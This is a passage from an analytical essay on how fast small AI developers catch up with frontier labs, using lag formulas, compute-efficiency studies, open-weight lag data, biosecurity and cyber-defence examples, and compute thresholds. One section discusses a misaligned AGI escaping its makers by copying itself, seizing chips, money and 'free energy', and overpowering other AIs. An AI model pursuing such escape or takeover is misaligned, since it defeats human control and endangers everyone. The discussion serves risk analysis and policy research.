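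The lag for the reasoning models was only four months, rather than years, because the university groups didn't have to pay for pretraining. A small team can follow closely when a company gives away a strong base model. If companies stopped doing so, the lag would probably go back to years.

Small teams have sometimes been first. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in less than a week and beat every other entry in the main image-recognition contest. The best image models of that time cost so little to train that a university could compete on equal terms. A smaller success was RoseTTAFold's ability to predict how two proteins fit together from their sequences alone, which was published about three months before DeepMind described a version of AlphaFold for the same job.

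There is no comparable case among general-purpose language models. Epoch AI points out that the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Small groups have contributed useful techniques, but large companies have reached each new level of general ability first.

### The attempts nobody hears about

A list of famous reproductions makes copying look easier than it is, because groups that run out of money or get a bad model seldom write a paper about it. EleutherAI's attempt to reproduce GPT-3 is on record because the group announced its plans early and eventually produced a smaller model. Leahy had also tried to copy GPT-2 as a student in 2019, but his model was much weaker than the original. Nobody has counted how many other groups tried, so we can't calculate a success rate. The table shows only the lags for the groups that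 did best.

Teams also choose which results to emphasize. Sky-T1 and s1 became known for matching o1-preview in mathematics, where short training on worked solutions helps most, but both scored well below it in science.

The public record may also be missing some successes. A group that had reproduced a dangerous system, or found a method it hoped to sell, would have good reason to keep quiet. A $10,000 run would be easier to hide than one that needs thousands of rented chips for months, so the record is probably more complete for expensive models than for cheap ones.

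## Does the frontier move away as fast as small actors advance?

By the time a small team matches a well-known model, the company that built it usually has a better one. Better methods and cheaper chips help both, but the company has more money to spend on them. Whether the gap between them shrinks depends on how fast the company's budget grows and on how one measures the gap.

### One improvement, two effects

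Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the situation with a short formula. A developer invests i dollars in computing. A function f_h, for hardware, turns the dollars into FLOP, and a function f_a, for algorithms, turns the FLOP into performance p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less money to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys higher performance. In 2017, for example, training a program to recognise the photographs in ImageNet with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, so almost anyone could do it, but a developer with $1,000 to spend could train a better one.

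Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, all with fixed budgets and the same methods. At first, none of them can train a model with a particular new ability. As efficiency rises, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the smaller one, and eventually the individual. By then, both companies have models that can do much more. As long as a larger budget buys better performance, efficiency gains that everyone shares cannot change how the three rank.

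They adapted this model from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who asked in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* what would happen if machines learned from less data. Tucker and colleagues found that this could weaken the advantage of companies with huge collections of data, but that those companies would also get better systems and might profit more from them. If a system makes users 5 percent more active, a company with a billion users gains far more than one with a thousand.

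The order can still matter less over time if performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised more than 99 percent of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so the richest developer has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. A threshold can make the order matter more. A self-driving car is worth little until it is safe enough to sell, and an improvement that gets only the richest developers past that point leaves them without competitors for a while. AGI is a threshold of this kind. Performance is unlikely to level off at human ability, since Go programs passed it long ago.

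Pilz and colleagues also relax the assumption that all developers have the same methods. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Some of the largest companies also design their own chips and pay less to use them than outside customers do. A secret that leaks after a year delays a small developer by at most a year, but some secrets may last longer.

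### How long a small developer waits

The earlier calculation of when a training run becomes affordable also works for the gap between two developers. If a small developer has 1/R of the leader's budget, and the cost of matching the leader's newest model falls by a factor of g each year, then:

wait = ln R ÷ ln g

Ten million dollars buys between 1/200 and 1/2,000 of the compute that the largest runs of late 2026 probably use, so R = 1,000 is a reasonable example. The table gives the wait for three values of g. The lowest value combines Patel and Han's 1.9-fold yearly gain with chips that improve by 49 percent a year, and applies to a developer who gets no help from stronger models. The middle value, 4, is roughly what Ho and colleagues' rate of algorithmic progress gives with the same chips. The highest, 13, comes from Roodman, who found that the price of an answer fell 13-fold a year. Training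 costs would fall about that fast if methods improved tenfold a year.

| Leader's budget ÷ small developer's | g = 2.8 | g = 4 | g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 | 4.5 years | 3.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 | 6.7 years | 5.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 100,000 | 11.2 years | 8.3 years | 4.5 years |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the budget gap, so even a huge gap delays a small developer by years rather than centuries. When g is 4, a developer with a hundredth of another small developer's budget waits less than twice as long as the other.

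### When the leader's budget grows

The formula gives the time a small developer must wait to reach today's frontier, and nothing the leader does later can change it. But the leader's next model will usually cost more to train. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six. Part of that growth comes from better chips, so training costs rise more slowly, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.5 times a year.

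If the leader spends 1,000 times as much as a small developer this year, and only the leader's budget grows, the ratio will be 3,500 next year and about 525,000 in five years. With g = 4, the small developer waits 5.0 years for this year's best model, 5.9 years for next year's, and 9.5 years for the best model of five years from now. In general, each year of progress at the frontier takes the small developer

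1 + ln h ÷ ln g

years to cover, where h is the yearly growth in the leader's budget. That comes to 1.9 years if g is 4, and 1.5 years if g is 13. The small developer reaches every level in the end but falls further behind all the time.

The leading companies' compute budgets can't keep growing at their current rate. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and both companies have so far taken a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI says this could end within a few years, when the top companies use so much of the supply that they can grow only as fast as chip production. The industry's yearly capital spending is already close to $1 trillion. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, or about 1.7-fold excluding improvements in performance per dollar.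 If leaders' budgets grew only 1.7-fold a year, a small developer with g = 4 would need 1.4 years to cover a year of frontier progress, down from 1.9.

Another limit, on the length of training runs, may come sooner. Frontier companies have been lengthening their runs about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical because newer chips and methods would overtake them. On current trends, developers would reach that length around 2027. Training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies bought more chips to make up the difference.

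### Checking the formula against real lags

Published lags usually measure the age of the frontier model that a follower can match today. This backward lag is shorter than the wait to match today's frontier model, because the leader used less compute to train the older one. In years, it is ln R ÷ ln(g × h). For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, the lag is about ten months if g is 4 and seven months if g is 13, assuming the leader's compute budget grows 3.5-fold a year.

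Open-weight models offer the best comparison, because compute-poor labs such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot make many of the strongest ones. Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have the higher score. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

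These lags are shorter than the formula gives for a tenfold gap. One explanation is distillation. The measurements probably also understate the lags, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks that their developers could not prepare for, and because the leading companies don't release all their best models.

Lags in computer security are similar. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find weaknesses in software and break into simulated company networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The lag was therefore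 four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for a newer Z.ai model in October 2026.

None of these followers is a small actor. The lag grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so if a small team could follow as skilfully as Z.ai does, a thousandfold gap should mean a lag of 12 to 21 months, three times that of a tenfold gap. The small teams' record suggests a longer delay. Olmo 3 cost about 1/370 as much to train as Grok 4. With g = 4, the formula gives a backward lag of 27 months, but Olmo 3 trailed GPT-4 by about 32 months.

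One compute-poor lab has done much better than the formula suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, and Grok 4, released six and a half months earlier, scores 147. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/86 as much as Grok 4. Renting the chips for such a run would cost about $13 million, only a little more than the richest small actors can spend. But Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, the estimate of its training compute is speculative, and the $13 million excludes the cost of the research behind Kimi.

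### The gap between American and Chinese compute

China is a follower with limited access to chips because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. Chinese companies have not been able to replace these at the same scale. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them.

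*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. The data center has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 and will probably stay far behind it until at least 2028.

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, but Chinese models have trailed by only seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

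The gap between Chinese and American models may now be growing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of the export controls, China's immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap may be "actually widening". Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, even though Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad. It was less sure about later years, since China may catch up in making chips.

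### Can ideas make up for a tenfold gap?

In the same essay, Epoch AI concludes that a lab with a tenth of a frontier company's compute probably could not close the gap by using its compute better than the leader does. That holds even if the lab invents better methods, copies the leader's methods and uses distillation.

Poorer labs have some advantages in inventing efficient algorithms. A shortage of chips forces them to economize, and they can more easily try strange ideas because a failed run costs them much less than it would cost OpenAI. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running. But testing ideas takes compute, which richer labs have more of, and some of the best ideas save more in larger runs. Richer labs can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000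 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for the cost of living in China, they still earn about twice as much.

Copying is faster than inventing, but it has limited benefit for the poorer lab. Even if the lab understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release, training a similar one would take perhaps three months, and the leader would use those months to improve. Frontier companies also learn from poorer labs by reading their papers, studying their open-weight models and hiring their staff.

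Of the three, only distillation clearly helps the follower more than the leader, but its several-fold saving would not close a tenfold gap.

The essay acknowledges that the evidence is limited and that a big breakthrough could change its conclusion. Its argument is convincing for ordinary improvements, because a lab that stays a few months behind in ability has not shown that it can get ahead. But it offers little evidence about the kind of discovery Byrnes expects, which might need few experiments. For a small actor, all three routes would have to make up for a gap a hundred times larger.

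### Why a growing lead might matter less

The comparisons so far measure the gap between developers in compute or time. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compare model quality instead and reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a developer with a small fixed budget will come to build models nearly as good as the leader's, even if the leader's budget grows exponentially.

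They start from a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its compute:

loss = 1.7 + 1,070 × C^(−0.155)

C is effective compute, and any loss above 1.7 is avoidable. Two developers begin with $1,000 each, enough for 10²⁰ FLOP at the price in the paper. Better methods multiply the effective compute of both by 2.8 every year, and better chips multiply it by another 1.4. One developer keeps spending $1,000, while the other increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year for the first developer and 14-fold for the second. After t years, the gap in loss is:

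gap = 1,070 × [(3.9^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

With these numbers, avoidable loss falls 19 percent a year for the developer with the fixed budget and 34 percent a year for the leader.

| Years | Leader's budget | Loss with $1,000 | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.550 | 2.550 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.150 | 1.949 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 1.995 | 1.810 | 0.18 |
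| 10 | $340 million | 1.802 | 1.714 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.735 | 1.702 | 0.03 |

The leader pulls ahead quickly at first, but after ten years its avoidable loss is down to 0.014, so even an infinite budget could lower its loss by no more than that. Meanwhile the small developer's loss keeps falling, and the gap can never be larger than the small developer's remaining avoidable loss.

The gap is widest after 3.3 years in this example, but that time depends heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues find that with an exponent of 0.057, which OpenAI researchers estimated in 2020, the leader's advantage grows for about ten years. They find that the growth of the leader's budget matters much less. If that growth slows or stops after five years, the gap hardly changes, because extra money buys so little by then.

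### What is a small gap in loss worth?

Most people care about what a model can do rather than how well it predicts text, so Gundlach and colleagues tried to translate loss into a more useful measure. As loss falls, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. By this measure, too, the leader first pulls ahead and the small developer later catches up. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer, because small differences in reliability multiply.

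Gundlach and colleagues also asked how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which model was better. The judge looks at the probability each model gives to every token of some human writing and accepts a 5 percent chance of being wrong. It needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, which comes to 13 tokens at the widest gap in the example and about 80 after 15 years. They take the increase as a sign that the models become harder to tell apart, and a real reader would need much more text. But 80 tokens is a short paragraph, so a gap that looks tiny in the table is still fairly easy to detect.

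Evidence from real models is mixed. The best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens to use have quickly closed in on the best models at any price. This supports convergence for people who run models, but the cheap models may have been expensive to train. To compare training budgets, Gundlach and colleagues had to use model size as a rough substitute for training compute. On that measure the gap seemed steady or growing, but they call the data inconclusive.

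OpenAI's models are better evidence against treating loss as a measure of ability. The scaling law predicts loss but leaves out post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 126 and 154 on Epoch AI's index. This 28-point difference is more than three times the eight-point gap between open-weight models and the frontier in early 2026.

Gundlach and colleagues accept this limit. Their argument concerns models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure whether it applies when models learn by trial and error or generate their own training data. They add that models with nearly the same average loss can differ greatly in ability. For instance, few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so learning to add barely lowers a model's loss.

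### Measures with and without a ceiling

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues worked out when the argument holds. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers any measure of performance that rises smoothly with compute. It calls the measure "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually disappears even though one's effective compute grows exponentially faster, and "mighty" otherwise.

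Every measure with an upper limit is meek, meaning the gap between the two developers shrinks toward zero, because both approach the same limit. If a measure has no upper limit and grows in a regular way, the gap shrinks toward zero only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The growth rates from the earlier example show where this boundary comes from. When compute grows 3.9-fold and 14-fold a year, its natural logarithm rises by about 1.4 and 2.6 a year, respectively. The difference between the two logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio approaches a constant just under two. Taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference of about 0.66. The gap in a measure that grows like log log C therefore levels off, and it closes only if the measure grows more slowly than that. Log log C already grows extremely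 slowly, rising only from 3.8 to 4.2 when compute increases from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP.

The same ability can often be measured on a scale with an upper limit or on one without. A model that is right 99 percent of the time looks almost as good as one that is right 99.9 percent of the time, but it makes ten times as many mistakes. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, but the leader can keep adding nines after the decimal point. Halving the error rate, however, takes about 90 times as much training compute.

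A chess program on a cheap phone can beat any human champion, so more computing power no longer helps against people, though it still helps against other programs.

For AI agents, Fogelson and colleagues use METR's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. They assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months and that a developer with a fixed budget follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. Both start at the level of GPT-4. Their formulas give these results:

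| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | 99.97% | 97% |

After ten years, someone who needs help with one-hour tasks would hardly notice the difference, but someone who wants to hand over a year of work could use only the frontier model. Fogelson and colleagues call these figures stylised and do not offer them as a forecast, but the example shows that the same trend can look like convergence or divergence depending on the length of the task.

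AGI is a fixed level of ability, so it belongs with the measures that have a ceiling. This favours small developers who want to reproduce it. However, the theorem doesn't show when they could do so, and the gap between them and the frontier usually widens before it narrows. Secret methods would also slow small developers down, but wouldn't stop them as long as some improvements become public.

Convergence helps a small developer much less if it wants to invent AGI first. Fogelson and colleagues exclude contests where only rank matters, such as a contract that goes to whoever has the best model, because a leader can win those with the slightest advantage. The race to invent AGI is such a contest, so a small developer could nearly match the frontier on every benchmark and still lose, unless it had a method that the leader lacked.

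## Is a small developer dangerous for what it can build or for how close it is to the leaders?

Suppose that in 2029 a small team trains a model as good as the best of 2026. By then the large companies will probably have much better ones. On the absolute view of danger, that gap makes no difference. If the team's model can help a novice make a virus that causes a pandemic, it can do so even when better models exist.

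On the relative view, the danger depends on how the model compares with the best that others have. People with better systems can find and repair weak points first, and can contain the weaker model. A lag of three years is therefore reassuring, because the defenders are three years ahead. On the absolute view the same lag is alarming, because in three years a great many people will be able to afford the dangerous ability.

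Yudkowsky expressed the absolute view, that a small developer is dangerous for what it can build, in a joke he called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Nobody has measured such a rate, but if it held, the minimum would fall from 145 to 130 in 22.5 years. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145, and about one in 44 has an IQ above 130, so the number of people who could destroy the world would rise about seventeenfold. The law leaves out anything that cleverer people might do to stop them.

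Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, draws a similar distinction between "frontier" and "fixed-capability" targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Someone who wants to know how close the world is to AGI can watch the few largest training runs, but guarding against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, means watching more people every year as the cost of reaching it falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with the enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

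### Time to adapt

A lag is useful to defenders only if they can do something with it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". During this time people know what cheap models will soon be able to do, and they can prepare. The world is then exposed for:

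time the defence needs − lag

A defence is ready in time if it takes less time to build than a small developer takes to catch up. Suppose a large company's model is the first that can carry out some kind of attack, and a small developer can train an equally capable model 12 months later. A defence that takes 6 months to build will be ready 6 months before the small developer's model. One that takes 24 months will leave everyone exposed for a year.

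| Lag | Exposure if the defence takes 6 months | Exposure if it takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months, roughly that of the best open-weight models | None | 18 months |
| 12 months | None | 12 months |
| 32 months, as for Olmo 3 behind GPT-4 | None | None |

The first row matters even though small developers don't train the best open-weight models, because anyone can download them.

Slow defences are a bigger problem when new dangers keep appearing. If frontier models gain a new dangerous ability every year, each ability takes 24 months to defend against, and small developers are 12 months behind, then small developers will always have one ability that nobody can yet stop. The leaders' constant one-year lead would not protect people from it.

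If defenders start work before the ability exists, each month of warning shortens the period of exposure by a month. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear enough forecast to begin work on defences.

Faster progress in efficiency has the opposite effect, because it shortens the lag. Defenders get better models too, but those models speed up only part of their work.

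*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides that work into avoidance, defence and remedy. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. Without needing a better model than the criminal's, the company can make its staff's contact details hard to find (avoidance), train staff to spot such emails and let very few people see the most sensitive files (defence), and put false documents on its servers so that a thief can't rely on what he steals (remedy).

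Knowing what to do is often not enough. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking came decades after its harms were widely understood. They also warn that some harm may be irreversible, in which case a late defence helps much less.

### Biological weapons

The view that a small developer is dangerous for what it can build is most convincing for biological weapons. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly weaker one. The attacker needs only one agent that works, while the defenders have to protect everybody.

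Much of the defence is also physical work that AI can speed up only a little. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. Regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, after more than 1.5 million people had died, and reaching half the world's population took about another year. Better AI could have saved only a few days on the design. It might save more time by predicting which vaccines will fail, but researchers would still have to wait to see how people in a trial respond, and factories would still have to make billions of doses.

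A stronger system would be more useful before an attack. Researchers could use it to develop drugs that work against many viruses, or a vaccine against all types of flu. Toner also suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for new diseases. She gives no estimate of how long any of this would take and does not claim to be an expert. Screening and stockpiles don't depend on the defenders' lead, because they would work just as well against an attacker with the best model.

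Small developers may also be closer to the frontier in biology than their budgets suggest. Pilz and colleagues note that specialised biological models can need very little compute. The first version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Renting that much compute today would cost roughly $220. Lags measured on general-purpose models could therefore overstate the time available before small developers catch up.

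An attacker who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, and governments can restrict the first two. The advice stays correct when someone else builds a newer model, so falling behind the leaders doesn't by itself make the older model less dangerous.

### Cyberattack

The view that danger depends on how close a developer is to the leaders is more convincing for software. A defender with a better model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker finds it, and attacks on that flaw stop working once users install the fix. Some people conclude that only the frontier matters, since a defender with GPT-6 could stop attacks by anyone with GPT-5. Toner thinks this defense will work to some extent in some cases. Large companies can also run far more copies of a model than a small attacker can, which would help them even if both sides had equally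 good models.

Anthropic put the idea into practice in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners took part at first and that they had more than 10,000 findings by June.

The best evidence that this helped comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which uses the records of all publicly disclosed flaws to compare large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the others, the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, including about 150 percent more high-impact ones. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, despite having many more to deal with.

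The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, mainly because attackers were already exploiting a smaller share on the day of disclosure. The number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws and attackers left the additional ones alone. The firms may have prevented attacks that would have come later, when cheaper models could find the same flaws, but a few months of data is too little to tell.

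The figures on fixes are less encouraging. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck counted 26,153 findings by early September. Only 2,736 had reached the public ledger where Anthropic records what happens to the flaws it reports, and the software's maintainers had fixed 202. By November they had fixed 217, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

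The number of serious holes still open may be lower than 26,000, because some findings may be wrong (Anthropic had withdrawn 245) and some repairs may be missing from the ledger, which Anthropic had not updated for more than three months. The numbers still fit with Mosk's results if the difference lies in who has to do the repairs. Mosk studied large firms, which have security teams to fix their own code. Many of the flaws in the ledger are in software that somebody else maintains, perhaps in their spare time. That person has to confirm the flaw, write a repair that breaks nothing else and publish it, and then every user has to install it. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still saw repair as the bottleneck when Anthropic opened its programme to more defenders in October.

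For software outside the large firms, this is slow compared with the four to seven months by which open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier in cyber tests. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview on that schedule, attackers could download it while most of the flaws in the ledger were still unfixed. AISI has doubted that open-weight models will repeat such a large jump so quickly, so defenders may have longer. Attackers will use whichever route is quickest, and a small developer that had to train its own model would take even longer.

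By October 2026, security teams were struggling to keep up with a rush of critical disclosures that people named "Black October", according to Lambert (2026) in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert takes this strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now trying to repair the internet. He expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off. Because disclosures are not attacks, the rush doesn't show how much harm open-weight models have done.

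Defence may also require permission that AI companies don't have. Pilz and colleagues point out that an AI defending a network may need access to sensitive systems and the authority to act without waiting for a person, which creates new risks. A better model also protects only those who are allowed to use it. Mosk found that independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws, spent less of their effort on firms with access to the model and more on the code of firms without it. This may have helped the firms left out of Glasswing, but a security gap between countries remained.

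Some protections work even if attackers find a flaw first. Bernardi and colleagues suggest backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid after an attack. They also note that terrorist groups may be more willing than governments to attack such targets because they fear retaliation less. A large lead in AI does little to deter attackers who don't expect to be found.

### Competition between companies and states

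In business, an old model is usually no threat to anyone with a new one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed lets one firm take profits before the others. A small developer whose AGI is three years out of date would make very little of this profit, even if its system were better than any human trader. The leader needs no defence against it as long as the leader keeps improving. A rival four months behind is a much greater threat, because one good idea or one mistake by the leader could put it ahead.

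In military competition, the danger depends partly on how close a developer is to the leaders. If two armies use AI to plan and to control weapons, the army with the better system may win even if both systems are far beyond human ability. Pilz and colleagues expect a defender's advantage to be largest against individuals and smallest against states and well-funded companies, which can train models much closer to the frontier.

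However, a weaker country doesn't always need to match a stronger one to deter it. A state with a few nuclear weapons can deter a state with thousands, because even a few explosions would be unacceptable. An older AGI might have the same effect if it could help a small state shut down its enemy's power grid or design a disease. The danger would again depend on what the system can do, and the stronger side's lead would matter only if it let that side block the attack.

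Toner's essay is a reply to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose strategy treats the two kinds of danger separately. They want to keep models that could help with catastrophic attacks away from terrorists indefinitely. For great powers, they describe a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. A large lead is then dangerous in itself, because it gives the states that are behind a reason to attack.

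In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe another problem with a large lead. By the time a smaller developer has a dangerous ability, the leader may have a more dangerous one. The leader is then better able to defend others, but an accident or a theft at the leading company could do more harm than anything the smaller developer can build.

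### An AGI that escapes its maker

If a small developer built a misaligned AGI, one with goals its makers did not intend, the system might copy itself to other computers and try to gain money and power even if nobody used it as a weapon. In the most hopeful version of the relative view, the world would already be full of stronger AI systems that act in people's interests.

Christiano made this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks aligned AI systems can reduce the danger by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that a misaligned system could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Free energy here means opportunities nobody has taken yet. Byrnes gives the examples of profitable businesses no one has started, chips no one has hacked or secured, and people no one has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation.

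In a world with few AI systems, an escaped AGI could earn money from obvious opportunities, rent or steal chips, and run more copies of itself. The AGI would have trouble getting started if earlier systems had already taken those opportunities, bid up the price of chips and closed the security holes. Much of this would happen as people put AI to ordinary use, without any single company having to carry out a plan to save the world.

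That could take years, but Christiano expects there to be time. He thinks that before any AI can overpower humanity with some spectacular new technology, other AI systems will either have transformed research or have killed people in "more boring ways". He still says in the same post that there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently take control from humans.

The argument also requires the earlier systems to be aligned. Pilz and colleagues point out that if advanced models are hard to control, people will have trouble using them for defence. Careful companies might slow down to make their systems safer, and so lose some of their lead. Even if every leading company recognised an uncontrollable design and refused to use it, falling costs would eventually let somebody else build it.

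Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* that free energy depends on the ability of the system looking for it, so a superintelligent AGI may find a great deal where a mediocre one finds none. He imagines mediocre AGIs spreading across the world's chips for five years before anything better appears. They would take every opportunity they could find, but a far more capable system could then outbid them, hack them or invent technology they had never thought of.

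He thinks more intermediate steps would not solve the problem, because even if AI went from mediocre to superintelligent in three or five steps, at least one step would be large enough for the newest system to overpower all earlier ones. The first system to get ahead could also increase its lead, for example by stealing chips and using them to steal more. An AI might prevent this by securing every data center on Earth, but any AI able to do that could take over the world itself.

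Byrnes doesn't rule out that the learning method he describes, which nobody has discovered yet, could reach superintelligence within a single training run. Tests might give little warning, because a system that keeps learning could fail a test one week and work out the answer the next. If a small group invented such a system first, it wouldn't lag behind the leaders, so defenders would have only the time between the first warning and the system's escape to prepare. People would then be exposed for nearly as long as the defence took to build. Toner does not apply the idea of adaptation buffers to AI takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

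Byrnes is right that the free energy available to a system depends on its ability, and this limits Christiano's argument even if progress is gradual. Earlier systems can use up the opportunities only if they are about as capable as the one that escapes. That would be the case if a small developer reproduced AGI years after the leaders and the leaders' systems were aligned, but not if a group found a much better method and used it first.

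But Byrnes's claim that some step must be overwhelmingly large depends on how quickly the new method improves. He gives no independent evidence for the size of the steps. If Greenblatt is right that an inefficient version would come first and run on a large company's cluster, defenders would have at least a year with a system of the same kind. They could find many of the weak points in that time, but the first seven months of Glasswing suggest that repairing them could take much longer.

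## How do efficiency gains wear away compute thresholds?

Defenders can prepare for a dangerous ability only if they know a model has it. Governments mostly use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies, to decide which developers must test their models and report the results.

More efficient algorithms weaken a fixed compute threshold because developers can reach the same capability with less compute and stay below it. Growing training budgets create a different problem, as more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold.

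### Why governments count computation

Regulators would prefer to measure how much harm a model could do, but they can't do that until the model exists. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, using the size of the model and the amount of text. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies do this anyway because large runs are expensive. Regulators can therefore require precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is in training.

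Training compute has also been a fairly good indicator of a model's ability, and it rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts most universities and start-ups. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so only once or twice a year.

Large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 50,000 H100s for three months at a quarter of their peak speed. A handful of companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips, and a cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the model or its training data. Even supporters of compute governance expect this advantage to fade. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that progress in hardware and software will erode many of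 the measures it discusses.

### The thresholds in law

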